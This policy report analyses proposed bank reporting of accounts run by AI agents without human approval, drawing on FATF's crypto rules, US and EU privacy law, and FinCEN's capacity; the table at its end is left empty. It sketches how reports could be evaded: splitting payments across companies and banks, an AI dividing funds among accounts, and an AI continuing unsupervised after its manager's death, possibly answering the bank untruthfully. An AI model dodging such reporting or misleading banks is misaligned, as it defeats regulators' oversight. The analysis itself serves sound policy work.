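The number of reports would depend mostly on how many business owners let software choose and make payments without their approval. The United States has about 36 million small businesses. If 1% of them did this, and one in five of those moved at least $10,000 a month in either direction, 72,000 accounts would qualify. Monthly reports on them would total 864,000 a year, or about 3% of FinCEN's current filings. If 10% did, the total would be 8.6 million, or nearly a third. The 1% and 10% figures are assumptions, but 10% could become realistic quickly if agents become standard office software.

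FinCEN has estimated that a non-bank firm without automated systems takes about 24 minutes to complete a cash report. At that speed, the smaller estimate would amount to about 170 full-time jobs. Banks would automate most of the work, so the actual burden would probably be much lower, but courts now expect FinCEN to estimate that burden before issuing an order.

Today the report would cover very few businesses whose AI earns the money, since most known ones take in far less than $10,000 a month. Most early reports would come from ordinary firms that let software manage their purchasing.

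The bank would file nothing for account A, because the owner approves the spending. It would report account B every month, with the owner's name and a note that nobody approves the payments. FinCEN could subtract the money paid out from the money received to find that the balance grows by $35,000 a month, without asking for the balance. None of the existing reports described so far would show that.

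Account C would appear only if the bank's information were up to date. The manager may have accurately told the bank that he approved every payment. After his death, the bank would keep relying on that answer until it asked again or noticed something wrong. Asking every business customer each year would help, if the AI answered truthfully.

### How would the bank know?

A firm like Meow knows when an agent uses its service, because the agent connects through a channel built for agents. Card networks and the developers of payment protocols are also working on ways to label agents' transactions. An ordinary bank may see only that someone logged in with the owner's password, though some banks can already detect when software is logging in.

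Even a reliable label shows only that software sent the instruction. The owner of account A might discuss each purchase with her AI, approve it in their conversation and let the AI send the payment. Her bank would see exactly what it sees from account B. An owner who clicks "approve" on 300 payments in two minutes without reading them would look like a careful supervisor on any form that records only whether a human approved.

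The bank would therefore have to ask the customer. The Minnesota order lets a bank rely on the customer's answers unless it knows of facts from the ordinary course of business that cast doubt on them. FinCEN gives the example of a birth year in the 1800s. For an AI report, the equivalent might be an owner who claims to approve each payment personally when the account has made payments every few minutes, day and night, for a week.

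An honest owner may not know the answer. She might have set a limit of $500 per payment and forgotten that the agent can change it. A deliberately false answer could be an offence under section 1014, which would give the bank an ordinary reason to file a SAR if it found out.

### Splitting the money

Customers can also avoid a fixed threshold by splitting their business. If an owner divided account B's business among five companies at five banks, each company would receive $8,000 a month, too little to trigger a report. FinCEN would receive no reports and could not add the amounts together. Lowering the threshold to $3,000 would force the owner to use at least fourteen companies to avoid reports, but the lower threshold would also cover many more small businesses.

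A human has to visit several branches to split cash, but an AI that already controls several accounts can divide electronic payments among them with almost no effort. The identity checks on each new account are a bigger obstacle, though an owner can pass them repeatedly under her real name because US law generally doesn't limit how many companies one person may own.

The law already forbids splitting transactions to evade a targeting order's reporting requirements, and a bank that saw signs of this would have to file a SAR under the evasion trigger. But splitting is an offence only if its purpose is to evade the report, and an AI may have other reasons to use several banks. Federal deposit insurance covers only $250,000 per company at each bank. Account B would pass that amount in a little over seven months, and a careful human treasurer would also open an account at a second bank at that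 point.

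## What does the extension of the rules to crypto firms show?

A new American report would cover only accounts at firms under American law, but an AI-run software company can bank almost anywhere. Governments had the same problem with crypto-assets and dealt with it through FATF. Countries adopt FATF's standards in national law without a treaty, and FATF and its regional partners publish assessments of how well they have done so. The crypto case shows how long it takes to bring a new kind of business under the reporting rules, and what the rules then catch.

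### From the first paper to the current rules

According to FATF's *Updated Guidance for a Risk-Based Approach to Virtual Assets* (2021), FATF first focused on firms that exchange crypto for ordinary money, in guidance it issued in 2015. People then began trading one crypto-asset for another without using a bank, so in October 2018 FATF amended Recommendation 15, its standard on new technologies. The amendment required countries to license or register crypto businesses, supervise them, and regulate them to prevent money laundering.

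| Date | What FATF did | Time since the 2018 change |
|---|---|---|
| June 2014 | Published its first paper on virtual currencies | |
| June 2015 | Issued guidance focused on exchangers | |
| October 2018 | Amended Recommendation 15 and defined the businesses it covers | |
| June 2019 | Adopted an interpretive note with detailed duties, and a first version of the current guidance | 8 months |
| October 2021 | Revised the guidance | 3 years |
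| February 2023 | Adopted a plan to strengthen implementation | 4 years 4 months |
| July 2026 | Published its seventh progress report | 7 years 9 months |

FATF calls the crypto firms its rules cover virtual asset service providers (VASPs). A VASP exchanges crypto-assets for ordinary money or for each other, transfers them, looks after them or the keys that control them, or provides financial services connected with their sale. It must do this as a business and "for or on behalf of another" (quoted in Norton Rose Fulbright's *New FATF guidance released on virtual assets and virtual asset service providers*), so someone who only trades or spends their own crypto is not a VASP.

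The 2019 note gave VASPs the same duties as banks, including customer checks, record-keeping and suspicious transaction reports. It also applied the "travel rule", which requires a firm sending crypto for a customer to collect details of the sender and recipient and pass them on securely with the transfer. If the company in account B used coins held at an exchange to pay a cloud provider, the exchange would send the company's name to the provider's exchange. The travel rule does not require either firm to record whether a human or an AI chose to pay.

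### How many countries comply

By April 2026, FATF and its partners had assessed 149 jurisdictions against the amended standard, according to FATF (2026). They rated one, the Bahamas, fully compliant, 51 largely compliant, 64 partially compliant and 33 non-compliant. The share rated at least largely compliant rose from about 24% in 2022 to 35%, although many more jurisdictions have been assessed since then. Fewer jurisdictions, 43 of the 149, fully or mostly met the requirement most relevant here, which covers customer checks, reports of suspicious activity and the travel rule.

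FATF also surveys governments, and 91 of the 109 that answered the question (83%) said they had passed a travel rule, up from 73% a year earlier. But the 109 leave out countries that ban crypto firms or have not decided what to do about them, and 58 of the 205 jurisdictions in FATF's network did not answer the survey. The 91 make up 44% of the whole network.

Enforcement is even rarer. Of the 91 jurisdictions, 55 had not issued any findings or taken any other supervisory action over the travel rule. The other 36, fewer than one in five of the network, had some experience of enforcing it. All these figures rely on governments' own answers.

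Counting countries makes the record look worse than it is, because small countries with hardly any crypto business count as much as the United States. FATF tracks a group of jurisdictions that account for about 97% of the global crypto market, and most of them report having the travel rule. The United States, Britain, Japan and Singapore all have it and are rated largely compliant.

But crypto firms can serve customers from anywhere, so a country with weak rules matters more than its size suggests. FATF describes offshore firms that advise customers to hide their location or give false information to get around local rules. Some of these firms pose as ordinary retail customers to open accounts at regulated exchanges. An owner who wanted to hide an AI's earnings could choose such a firm, but she would lose the protection of a supervised one.

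The share of surveyed governments that partly or completely ban crypto firms rose from 11% in 2023 to 23% in 2026. FATF allows bans but warns that they only work if someone looks for the firms that ignore them.

### New reporters, same trigger

The 2018 change expanded the list of firms that must report but kept the same trigger for reporting. Under Recommendation 20, a VASP, like a bank, must therefore report funds it suspects are proceeds of crime or related to terrorist financing.

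Suppose account B's customers start paying in stablecoins, which are crypto-assets designed to hold a steady value, usually one dollar. If the company keeps the coins at a licensed exchange, the exchange runs the same checks as the bank and has no more reason than the bank to report the payments. Extending the rules to crypto firms therefore closed a gap that criminals could use to move money, without changing how lawful earnings are treated.

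The standard also works only through intermediaries, so it misses direct payments between an AI's self-held wallet and its customers' wallets. FATF calls the lack of a responsible firm in such transfers a "structural gap". Of the 66 governments that rated the risk, 58 rated it high, but only 31 of 133 collect and assess data on the size of these flows. FATF tried to estimate the total but could not give definitive figures because data companies' numbers differed too much. The US proposal to make exchanges report large dealings with self-held wallets would have narrowed the gap, but FinCEN withdrew it.

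Anyone can watch the transfers on a public blockchain, but the addresses don't carry names. The Global Coalition to Fight Financial Crime brings together banks, officials and campaigners. Participants at its October 2026 summit described identifying who controls a wallet as a problem that no institution is responsible for solving, according to the coalition's *Financial Crime Fighting in the Digital Age* (2026).

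FATF's experience with decentralised finance (DeFi) is closer still to the problem of an AI with nobody in charge. DeFi programs run on a blockchain and let people lend, borrow or exchange crypto without a company in the middle. FATF's standards apply if somebody controls a program or has enough influence over it, even if that person is hard to find. A program that nobody controls falls outside the standards, though FATF asks countries to reduce the risks by other means.

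In practice, 132 of the 142 governments in the 2026 survey had not identified a single DeFi operation in their territory that qualified as a VASP. Four required such operations to get a licence, two had licensed one, and one had taken enforcement action. Lack of effort explains some of this, since only 26 had assessed the risks. But governments also told FATF that these operations cross borders and often have no legal entity behind them, and that supervisors lack the expertise to work out who controls them.

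A rule on AI-controlled money would raise the same question. Account C is an easier case than most of DeFi because it has a registered company and a bank that can be made to answer questions. An AI with its own keys and no company also has no bank to question.

### Which firms around an AI agent are already covered?

An AI agent that earns and spends is in the position of a VASP's customer, because it trades with its owner's or company's money and does not handle crypto for outsiders. If the AI in account B started exchanging coins for the public, the company would become a VASP and would itself have to report suspicious customers to the FIU.

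The firms that supply agents with wallets and payment tools look much more like VASPs. FATF's guidance broadly covers businesses that provide crypto services for others or "actively" facilitate them. The table shows how I read that test for suppliers an agent might use, though national laws differ.

| Supplier | Likely position |
|---|---|
| Wallet service that holds the keys for the agent's owner | VASP |
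| Service that holds a buyer's coins until the seller delivers | Probably a VASP |
| Service that relays a payment the agent has already signed | Unclear; it moves the payment along but never holds the coins |
| Publisher of free software that lets an agent hold its own keys | Probably not a VASP |
| Bank or card issuer that gives an agent a card | Not a VASP for this, but usually a reporting institution already |
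| Developer of the AI model | No |

A government that wanted to know about crypto held by AIs could therefore ask many of the firms that already have reporting duties, without creating a new category of reporting firm. It would miss the agents that use free software to hold their own keys, and those agents also have the least human supervision.

### The American proposal on stablecoin issuers

The United States is now adding companies that issue stablecoins for payments to the list. Congress passed the GENIUS Act, which created federal rules for these companies, in July 2025. On 8 April 2026, FinCEN and the Treasury's sanctions office proposed the anti-laundering part of those rules, with comments due by 9 June, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Sullivan & Cromwell Discusses FinCEN-OFAC Proposed Rule on Anti-Money Laundering* (2026).

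Treasury's proposal would make licensed stablecoin issuers a new category of financial institution, according to Morrison Foerster's *Treasury Proposes New AML/CFT and Sanctions Obligations for Payment Stablecoin Issuers*. Arnold & Porter's *Implementing the GENIUS Act* says they would have to run compliance and sanctions programmes, keep records, report suspicious activity and be technically able to block forbidden transactions. Sidley's *FinCEN, Office of Foreign Assets Control Propose Anti-Money-Laundering Program and Sanctions Requirements* notes that the proposal does not cover the separate requirement to identify customers.

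Stablecoin issuers matter for AI agents because payment systems such as x402 use stablecoins. But Morrison Foerster reports that issuers' duties towards customers would generally cover only "primary market" relationships, those with people who buy coins from the issuer or redeem them there. An agent that receives coins from its own customers and spends them with its suppliers never deals with the issuer, so the issuer would not have to ask who owns the wallet or whether software controls it.

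The issuer would still have some responsibility for coins that change hands later. Orrick's *FinCEN and OFAC Propose Rule for Payment Stablecoin Issuers* (2026) describes the programmes as covering a stablecoin from issuance through secondary-market activity. Many issuers can already freeze coins in a stranger's wallet. FATF gives the example of an issuer that froze more than $29 million linked to a Cambodian financial group suspected of laundering. The group responded by launching its own stablecoin, which it advertised as impossible to freeze.

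So a government could order a freeze on stablecoins in an AI's self-held wallet without learning that an AI held them. It would need a legal reason for the order, and earning the money lawfully isn't one.

### What FATF has said about AI

FATF held a roundtable on AI in June 2025. That October its members agreed a paper, *Artificial Intelligence and Deepfakes*, warning that criminals could exploit generative AI and AI agents (FATF, 2025). The paper defines AI agents as "autonomous systems capable of making decisions and taking actions without human intervention", which would describe the AI in account C quite well.

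Yet every scenario in the FATF paper starts with a criminal. In one, a professional launderer builds agents that shop, gamble and move small sums between accounts when the risk of detection is lowest. In another, agents recruit people to lend their bank accounts, then run hundreds of those accounts at once. In a third, a sanctions-evasion specialist uses an agent to find countries with weak controls. The paper does not discuss an agent that earns money honestly and keeps it.

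Later statements also treat AI as a tool for crime. An April 2026 declaration by ministers from FATF's member countries mentions AI as a technology that can facilitate illicit finance, according to Plenitude Consulting's *FATF Issues Biennial Ministerial Declaration* (2026). The July 2026 progress report on crypto describes thefts, including fake job interviews in which criminals used deepfake video to win victims' trust and steal over $1 million. It also warns that criminals can run openly available models on their own hardware to avoid the safeguards of commercial AI services.

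The 2025 paper points to Recommendation 15, which already applies and requires firms to identify and assess the risks of new technologies. FATF describes this as a strong foundation for work on autonomous agents. A bank that launches accounts for AI agents should therefore already have assessed how launderers might use them, and to do that properly it would have to know which accounts agents run. Supervisors could ask for this assessment, but it concerns laundering and terrorist financing, and it stays with the firm.

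### Would the same route work for AI?

The crypto precedent is encouraging because it shows that governments can extend the rules to a new kind of business without ratifying a treaty. FATF defined a business that had barely existed ten years earlier, and within eight years 91 governments had passed a rule requiring those businesses to identify the sender and recipient of a transfer. Countries acted because FATF publishes its ratings and because a bad rating can make foreign banks wary of dealing with a country. An equivalent standard for firms that supply AI agents with accounts could use the same assessors, and in many cases the same licensed firms, so it might well spread faster.

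Extending the rules to AI agents could also be as slow as it was for crypto firms. If FATF amended its standards for AI agents in January 2027 and countries moved at the speed they did for crypto, about 36 would have begun enforcing the change by October 2034. AI agents went from losing money in an office shop to running businesses without human decision-makers in about a year. By the time most countries had a rule, its definitions would describe an old generation of products, as the 2015 guidance on exchangers did by 2018.

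The larger obstacle is that FATF exists to fight money laundering, terrorist financing and the financing of weapons of mass destruction, and an AI that earns money lawfully is doing none of these. FATF added terrorist financing to its remit in 2001 and weapons proliferation in 2012, but in both cases the UN Security Council had already told countries to stop the payments. Governments have no such agreement about lawful earning by an AI. Some would see the AI as a risk and others as a successful software company, so peer pressure among them would be weak.

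FATF could take a smaller step within its current remit by asking countries to make banks and VASPs record whether software can move a customer's money without human approval, on the ground that firms need this information to judge laundering risk. FATF would not have to say that lawful AI earnings are suspicious, and firms would already have the information if a government later wanted reports.

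## What limits do constitutions and data-protection law set?

A legally authorized reporting rule could still violate someone's rights. The AI has no rights to assert, because the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects "the people" against unreasonable searches and European data-protection law protects living humans. But a report on account B would give the government the owner's name and her company's income every month, and a more detailed report would also name the customers who buy the code. The bank also has rights at stake, because it must collect the data and hand it over.

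These laws protect fewer people in the case of Account C. EU data-protection law generally does not cover dead people, so a report could freely name the dead manager. In the United States, the company would keep its protection against unreasonable searches, but somebody would have to hire a lawyer to use it.

### Cash reports and the Fourth Amendment

Banks, bank customers and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) sued over the BSA in 1972, soon after its first rules took effect. A trial court struck down the part on domestic transactions because the Act let the Treasury demand a report on almost any payment, down to personal checks. In *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed that ruling, six to three. The Court judged only the rule the Treasury had issued, which covered cash transactions above $10,000.

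The justices found that rule reasonable for the banks. The reports concerned "abnormally large transactions in currency", and a bank already knew most of the details. The Court also accepted that a bank would sometimes have to ask a customer for something "simply because the Government wants it", since the information was limited and Congress had a tenable reason to think that people misused such transactions.

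That last condition is a problem for a rule on AI-run accounts. Congress had heard evidence that criminals moved large sums in cash, but it has made no such finding about accounts run by software, and earning money lawfully is not misuse.

The ruling in *Shultz* was also narrow. None of the customers who sued had claimed to make a cash transaction above $10,000, so the Court held that they lacked standing and decided only the banks' claim. Justice Powell, joined by Justice Blackmun, added that a significant extension of the reports would raise "substantial and difficult constitutional questions". He wrote that "financial transactions can reveal much about a person's activities, associations, and beliefs", and that officials could read the reports without asking a judge. Without those two justices, the majority would have had four votes out of nine.

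Two years later, the Court ruled on a customer's own claim in *United States v. Miller* (1976). Federal agents had used subpoenas that Mitch Miller called defective to get his records from two banks while investigating an illegal whiskey still. The Court held that he had no reasonable expectation of privacy in checks and deposit slips he had voluntarily given his banks, a rule known as the third-party doctrine. Congress responded with the Right to Financial Privacy Act, which does not protect companies like those in accounts A, B and C.

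### Has phone tracking changed the rule for bank records?

The doctrine has weakened for phone location data. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police conduct a search when they obtain a week of location records from a phone company, even though the company owns the records. *Chatrie v. United States* (June 2026) extended this to location data that Google held. Police had asked Google which phones were within 150 metres of a credit union around the time of a robbery. The vote was six to three, with five justices behind Justice Kagan's opinion, according to WilmerHale's *The Fourth Amendment Moves to the Cloud* (2026).

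Both decisions contrast location data with bank records. The Court reasoned that a phone's location data reveals far more than checks do, and that people do not really choose to share it, since modern life is hard to manage without a phone.

An AI's owner could argue that both reasons now apply to banking. Miller's file held checks and deposit slips, but a card history shows where a person ate, travelled and saw a doctor, and living without a bank account is about as hard as living without a phone. If the Supreme Court accepted that argument, reports would not be exempt just because they were small, because the Court in *Chatrie* also rejected the government's claim that two hours of data was too little to count as a search.

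Lower courts have not extended *Carpenter* to financial records. Within weeks of that decision, the Eleventh Circuit held in *Presley v. United States* (2018) that a lawyer's clients could not use the Fourth Amendment to stop the tax authority from getting his bank records. The Fifth Circuit ruled in *United States v. Gratkowski* (2020) that a customer had no privacy interest in a crypto exchange's records of his transactions or in the public blockchain. In *Harper v. Werfel* (2024), the First Circuit reached the same result for a customer of an exchange that had given the tax authority data on more than 14,000 customers. The Supreme Court declined to hear that case in 2025. An AI's owner who sued today would therefore probably lose on the bank's ordinary records.

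A firm that has to report may have a stronger Fourth Amendment claim than its customers. In 2019 a federal judge in New York, Paul Engelmayer, blocked a city ordinance that would have made Airbnb and similar platforms send monthly data on their hosts' rentals. The city suspected some hosts of illegal short-term rentals but wanted records on all of them. Engelmayer held that the platforms had their own Fourth Amendment interest in their business records and that the demand was probably unreasonable. The city later settled for a narrower law. This is only a trial court ruling, but the ordinance is more like a monthly reporting requirement for AI-run accounts than the cash-reporting rule in *Shultz* is.

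### The Corporate Transparency Act in court

The most recent test of reporting without suspicion concerned the Corporate Transparency Act, which required companies to report their owners to FinCEN. A trial judge in Alabama struck it down in 2024 because he thought Congress's power to regulate commerce between states did not extend to the act of forming a company.

In *National Small Business United v. U.S. Department of the Treasury* (2025), the Eleventh Circuit reversed the district court. It held that the Corporate Transparency Act regulates economic activity because it applies to companies that already exist and limits how secretly they may do business. It also held that Congress could reasonably conclude that anonymous companies, taken together, affect interstate commerce. A rule on AI-run accounts should easily pass this part of the test, since a company that sells $40,000 of software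 a month is clearly engaged in commerce.

On the Fourth Amendment, the court gave three reasons for upholding the Act:

- It applied uniformly, so no official could pick on a particular company.
- It required no more detail than the cash reports in *Shultz*.
- Agencies could see the information only on request and in defined circumstances, and auditors had to check how the Treasury used it.

The challengers had attacked the Act "on its face", so they had to show that it had hardly any valid use. A company with unusual facts could still bring its own case.

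A federal judge in Michigan, Robert Jonker, had reached the opposite conclusion in March 2025. He held that collecting personal details on millions of law-abiding owners, in case a few proved to be criminals, was an unreasonable search. The Eleventh Circuit did not fully answer that reasoning. The cash rule applied to one unusual event at a time, whereas the Act applied to companies merely because they existed. A monthly report on account B falls between the two, because its company has to do business before anyone reports it, but the reports then continue for as long as it operates.

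The Alabama challengers to the Corporate Transparency Act asked the Supreme Court to take their case in April 2026, with support from West Virginia and 24 other states (U.S. Supreme Court, *No. 25-1201*, 2026). The states warned that the Act "could spring back to life" under another administration, as quoted in Thomson Reuters' *Corporate Transparency Act challenges still pending as SCOTUS term wraps up*. A second group of challengers asked the justices to step in before the Fifth Circuit had ruled (Grossman, Shapiro and colleagues, *Petition for Writ of Certiorari Before Judgment*, 2026).

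The government replied that little remained in dispute now that the Treasury had exempted every American company. In *Brief for the Respondents in Opposition*, Sauer, McArthur and colleagues (2026) estimated the yearly cost of reporting at about $22 million, down from about $9 billion. They added that foreigners outside the United States have no Fourth Amendment rights, and that only one appeals court had decided the constitutional questions. On 5 October 2026 the Supreme Court refused to hear either case (Law360, *Justices Won't Hear Corporate Transparency Act Challenges*).

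The refusal did not decide the merits, so the Eleventh Circuit's decision binds only federal courts in Alabama, Florida and Georgia, and judges elsewhere can still follow Jonker. According to a case summary for the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida, Fidelity argued that the rule on home purchases would also violate the Fourth Amendment and would raise the company's yearly reporting by 4,000%. The government answered that customers have no privacy interest in what they tell a financial institution, and Judge Berger upheld the rule.

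### What the EU Charter requires

European courts have no third-party doctrine. The European Court of Human Rights held in *M.N. and Others v. San Marino* (2015) that a person's bank records are part of private life even though a bank holds them. In EU law, the main protections are Articles 7 (private life) and 8 (personal data) of the Charter of Fundamental Rights. Article 52 allows governments to limit these rights only by a law that leaves their core intact, serves an aim the EU recognises as being in the general interest, and is necessary and proportionate to that aim. A limit is necessary if nothing less intrusive would work about as well, and proportionate if its benefit justifies the intrusion that remains.

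The EU's top court, the Court of Justice, applied this strictly in *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014). An EU directive had made phone and internet companies keep records of everyone's communications, though not their content, for between six months and two years. The Court annulled it because it covered people with no link, even a remote one, to serious crime, set no proper limits on who could see the data, and did not base the storage period on objective criteria. In *Tele2 Sverige* (2016), the Court ruled out similar national laws. In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), it allowed blanket retention for a limited time when a country faces a serious and genuine threat to its national security.

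The 2022 ruling in *Ligue des droits humains* is closer to financial reporting, because it concerns data that airlines send to the government. An EU directive requires airlines to give national units the booking details of all passengers, whether or not they are suspected of anything. The Court let the directive stand but narrowed it. Governments may use the data only against terrorism and serious crime with a link to air travel, and after six months they may keep it only for passengers against whom there is objective evidence. The directive had allowed them to keep everyone's data for five years.

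Later in 2022 the Court ruled on company ownership in *WM and Sovim*. EU law had opened national ownership registers to the public, and a businessman in Luxembourg said this put his family at risk of kidnapping. The Court struck down public access as a serious interference with the owners' rights. It held that fighting money laundering is mainly the job of authorities and banks, and that transparency about private people does not by itself justify such access. Authorities and banks kept their access. The ruling would therefore not stop an FIU from receiving reports on AI-run companies, but it would stop a government from publishing a list of their owners.

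### Can EU law require reports on lawful conduct?

A 2018 EU directive already requires advisers, and sometimes taxpayers, to report cross-border tax arrangements with certain features, even when the arrangements are legal. The Court of Justice upheld this requirement in *Belgian Association of Tax Lawyers* (2024), accepting that governments may ask about lawful schemes to see where tax avoidance is growing.

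Since 2024, EU payment firms have also had to report any payee who receives more than 25 cross-border payments in a quarter, to help find VAT fraud. An AI-run shop with thirty foreign customers in a quarter would already appear in that database. The database keeps the data for five years but does not record that an AI runs the shop. The Court has not ruled on this system.

The Court was less tolerant in a 2020 case against Hungary, which had made associations register and disclose donors once their foreign funding passed a threshold. It objected that Hungary treated all such money as suspect on principle, without pointing to a genuine threat. The tax cases differed mainly because tax authorities could name a loss that the reports would help prevent. A government that called AI-run companies dangerous merely because software runs them would face the same objection as Hungary.

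The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) also limits banks by requiring a legal basis for every use of personal data. The obvious basis for reporting is "legal obligation", but the obligation must come from a law that states its purpose and is proportionate. If a European bank suspected no crime but voluntarily sent its FIU a list of customers who let an AI run their business, it would struggle to find a legal basis for doing so.

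Under the GDPR's purpose-limitation rule, data collected for one purpose cannot automatically be reused for another. Suppose that, to assess laundering risk, banks record whether software can move a customer's money, and five years later a ministry wants to use those records to measure AI wealth. In the United States, a new rule could permit this, but in the EU it would require its own law that passed the Charter test.

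Governments may still ask for data in bulk. A 2022 case concerned the Latvian tax office's demand that a car-sales website supply monthly data about the people advertising there. The Court allowed such requests in principle, but only for the data and period that a specified purpose requires.

### One rule under both tests

The monthly report proposed earlier would cover accounts that move more than $10,000 a month without human approval. In the United States, the owner of account B could do little to challenge the totals in it, since *Miller* covers what the bank knows from running the account. But the bank would ask when a human last approved a payment only because the government wanted to know, so that part of the rule would depend on the conditions in *Shultz*. The question is short and clearly defined, which meets the condition that information be limited. The misuse condition is harder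 to meet, because the government would need findings that people use AI-run accounts for fraud or to hide who controls a company.

A government lawyer could try to do without those findings by citing *United States v. Morton Salt Co.* (1950), on which *Shultz* relied. The Court wrote in *Morton Salt* that agencies may satisfy themselves that corporate behaviour is "consistent with the law and the public interest". The reference to the public interest would help, because that is what people who worry about AI wealth are worried about. But the case concerned a company already under an order to stop certain practices, and a judge like Engelmayer or Jonker would probably point that out.

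The rule would also have to leave out customers and suppliers. If the AI ran a campaign group, reports that named them would reveal the group's donors. The ACLU raised this concern about bank records in *Shultz*, but the Court called it premature. In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), the Court struck down a California rule that made charities disclose their major donors to the state, partly because officials rarely used the information.

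An American court would probably uphold the reporting requirement if Congress made findings about misuse and the fields stayed this narrow. Without such findings, the outcome would depend heavily on which court heard the case.

In the EU, necessity would be the hardest test for the same report to meet. To learn how many AI-run accounts exist and how fast they are growing, a government could use totals from banks without names. It does need names to be able to question an owner or have software switched off, but then the $10,000 threshold is hard to defend. An account that receives $10,000 a month is a small business, and the Court would ask what danger it poses. With a threshold of $1 million a month, the government would have a better answer and would collect data on far fewer people.

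A version in which the bank sends the totals under a code and keeps the owner's name might be lawful at the lower threshold. The FIU could get the name only by showing an independent body, such as a court, a specific reason. The Charter would still apply, because a code that somebody can reverse counts as personal data, but the intrusion would be much smaller.

The table shows how much each safeguard would help.

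| Feature of the rule | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow fields: monthly totals, with no customers or suppliers | Important; *Shultz* and the Eleventh Circuit both relied on limited information | Essential, under the GDPR as well as the Charter |
| Short retention: deletion after six months unless evidence emerges | Helpful but probably not decisive | Close to essential since the air-passenger ruling |
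| Limited access: requests for stated purposes, with audits | Important; the Eleventh Circuit counted it in the Act's favour | Essential, with independent approval before officials see names |
| Findings that people misuse such accounts | Probably needed | Needed if the stated purpose is fighting crime |
| A high threshold | Helpful | Probably needed if reports carry names |

Deleting reports after six months would make them less useful for tracking an account's growth over several years, which worries people most. Account B would gain $210,000 in six months, and the FIU could see its longer-term growth only by keeping the older figures. EU law would let the FIU keep those figures indefinitely once it had removed everything that could identify the owner. The FIU could then chart how AI-run accounts grow as a group, but could not follow account B.

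## Which agency should receive the reports?

If a rule on AI-run accounts survived these challenges, banks would by default send the reports to the FIU, where they already send their other reports. But FIUs look for crime, and most of the specialists who could judge whether an AI is dangerous work elsewhere.

An agency receiving these reports would need:

- legal power to collect and use reports on customers who have broken no law;
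- analysts who can tell a dangerous AI operation from an ordinary software company;
- power to intervene, or to refer the case to someone who can;
- secure systems and secrecy rules, because the reports contain private business records;
- partners abroad, because an AI can move its money to another country within minutes.

### What an FIU is for

The Egmont Group's *Financial Intelligence Units* describes four models of FIU. An administrative FIU is a "buffer" that receives reports from banks and passes some of them to the police or prosecutors. A law enforcement FIU works alongside existing police systems. A judicial FIU belongs to the judicial branch, which can freeze accounts and seize funds. A hybrid FIU combines at least two of these.

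*Connecting the Dots* (Freigang, Marinoni and Subramaniam, 2026), a study of 20 countries for the anti-corruption group Transparency International, classifies 15 of their financial intelligence units (FIUs) as administrative, four as law enforcement (the United States, Britain, Ireland and Singapore) and one, in Cyprus, as hybrid. The American label is debatable, since FinCEN belongs to the Treasury and leaves criminal investigations to other agencies. An administrative FIU would suit reports of lawful AI earnings best, because sending a customer's records straight to the police looks like an accusation.

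All four models share the purpose set out in FATF's *Recommendation 29*. The version published by CFATF, FATF's Caribbean partner body, describes the FIU as a national centre for suspicious transaction reports and "other information relevant to money laundering, associated predicate offences and terrorist financing". National law can add threshold reports, so a legislature could easily require banks to report AI-run accounts to the FIU. Passing those reports on is harder because, under the standard, an FIU should share information on its own initiative when it has grounds to suspect one of those crimes, and a lawful account doesn't provide such grounds.

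FinCEN's own statute has the same gap, because Account B fits none of the purposes it lists. Under the U.S. Code's *Financial Crimes Enforcement Network*, FinCEN analyses and shares data to identify possible crimes, support investigations, find breaches of the BSA, spot trends in financial crime and help intelligence work "to protect against terrorism".

PolicyRisk's *Financial Crimes Enforcement Network* reproduces the full section, which includes two clauses that leave more room for FinCEN to receive the reports. FinCEN must employ experts in emerging technology, though their job is to help fight money laundering and terrorist financing. The Treasury Secretary may also give it "other duties and powers", but presumably only ones that Congress has given the Treasury. Another clause requires FinCEN's procedures to screen out information closely tied to the exercise of constitutional rights,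 so if an AI ran a campaign group, FinCEN might have to leave some of the group's reports out of its database.

### How much can FinCEN read?

FinCEN received 4.8 million SARs and 21.5 million reports on large cash transactions in the 2025 fiscal year, according to its *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). All filings totalled nearly 29 million, according to its *Congressional Budget Justification and Annual Performance Plan and Report*, and the agency had the equivalent of 259 full-time staff. That is about 112,000 filings per employee, compared with 26,000 at the Dutch FIU, and many FinCEN employees write or enforce rules rather than analyse reports.

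Congress gave FinCEN $185.2 million in new money for fiscal 2026. For 2027 the agency asked for $25 million more and 42 extra posts. Twenty would go to simplifying the rules and reducing the burden on firms, ten to the new stablecoin law, and four to using AI to analyse reports. The rest would be for work on child exploitation or with police. FinCEN requested none for studying AI systems that control money.

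Reports on AI-run accounts need not overwhelm FinCEN, because software could sort them. The earlier estimate was that 72,000 accounts move at least $10,000 a month without human approval. If 1% of them listed "none" as the living person who could stop the software, analysts would have 720 cases a year. At one working day each, those cases would take about three people. Ten times as many accounts would take about thirty people, or more than a tenth of FinCEN's staff. The 1% is an assumption, and a day may be too little for a case that turns out to be serious.

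FinCEN writes relatively few analyses itself, about 540 in 2025, and instead lets other agencies search the database. 464 federal, state and local agencies have access to its search tool. Those agencies, and a few federal agencies that hold the data in their own systems, made more than 63.9 million searches that year.

Even so, law enforcement agencies open only a small share of the routine reports. *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), from Congress's audit office, the GAO, found that they had used FinCEN's portal to access about 5.4% of the cash reports filed from 2014 to 2023. A report on every AI-run account above a threshold would resemble a cash report more than a SAR, so most would probably go unread. That would be a serious problem if the aim is to find one dangerous AI among thousands of harmless businesses, but a minor one if the government only wants to count the accounts and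 add up the money.

Auditors have also struggled to find out what the reports achieve. GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* (2022) found that most agencies did not record how they used the reports. GAO's *Anti-Money Laundering* (2024) found that only 2% to 10% of users had answered FinCEN's satisfaction surveys, and that the government had no complete data on the results of its laundering investigations. In July 2025, the Justice Department closed the office that was building a system to collect such data. In FinCEN's latest survey, 91% of respondents called FinCEN's data valuable, but FinCEN warns that low response rates may limit what the survey can show.

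Investigators mostly use intelligence they have asked for, which is the most worrying finding for a rule on lawful accounts. According to Freigang and colleagues, investigators in some countries used up to 97% of the intelligence they had requested, but as little as 3% of what the FIU sent them unprompted. These are extremes, not averages, but American figures show a similar pattern. The IRS (2026) reports that its criminal investigators searched FinCEN's filings in 94% of their cases in 2025, but only 11.7% of the investigations they opened began with a filing. Nobody will be investigating account B when its first report arrives, so that report will be unrequested, the kind of intelligence that agencies use least.

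### Comparing the candidates

The table gives a rough judgment of each candidate against the five needs.

| Recipient | Use of reports on lawful activity | AI expertise | Power to act | Secrecy | Partners abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
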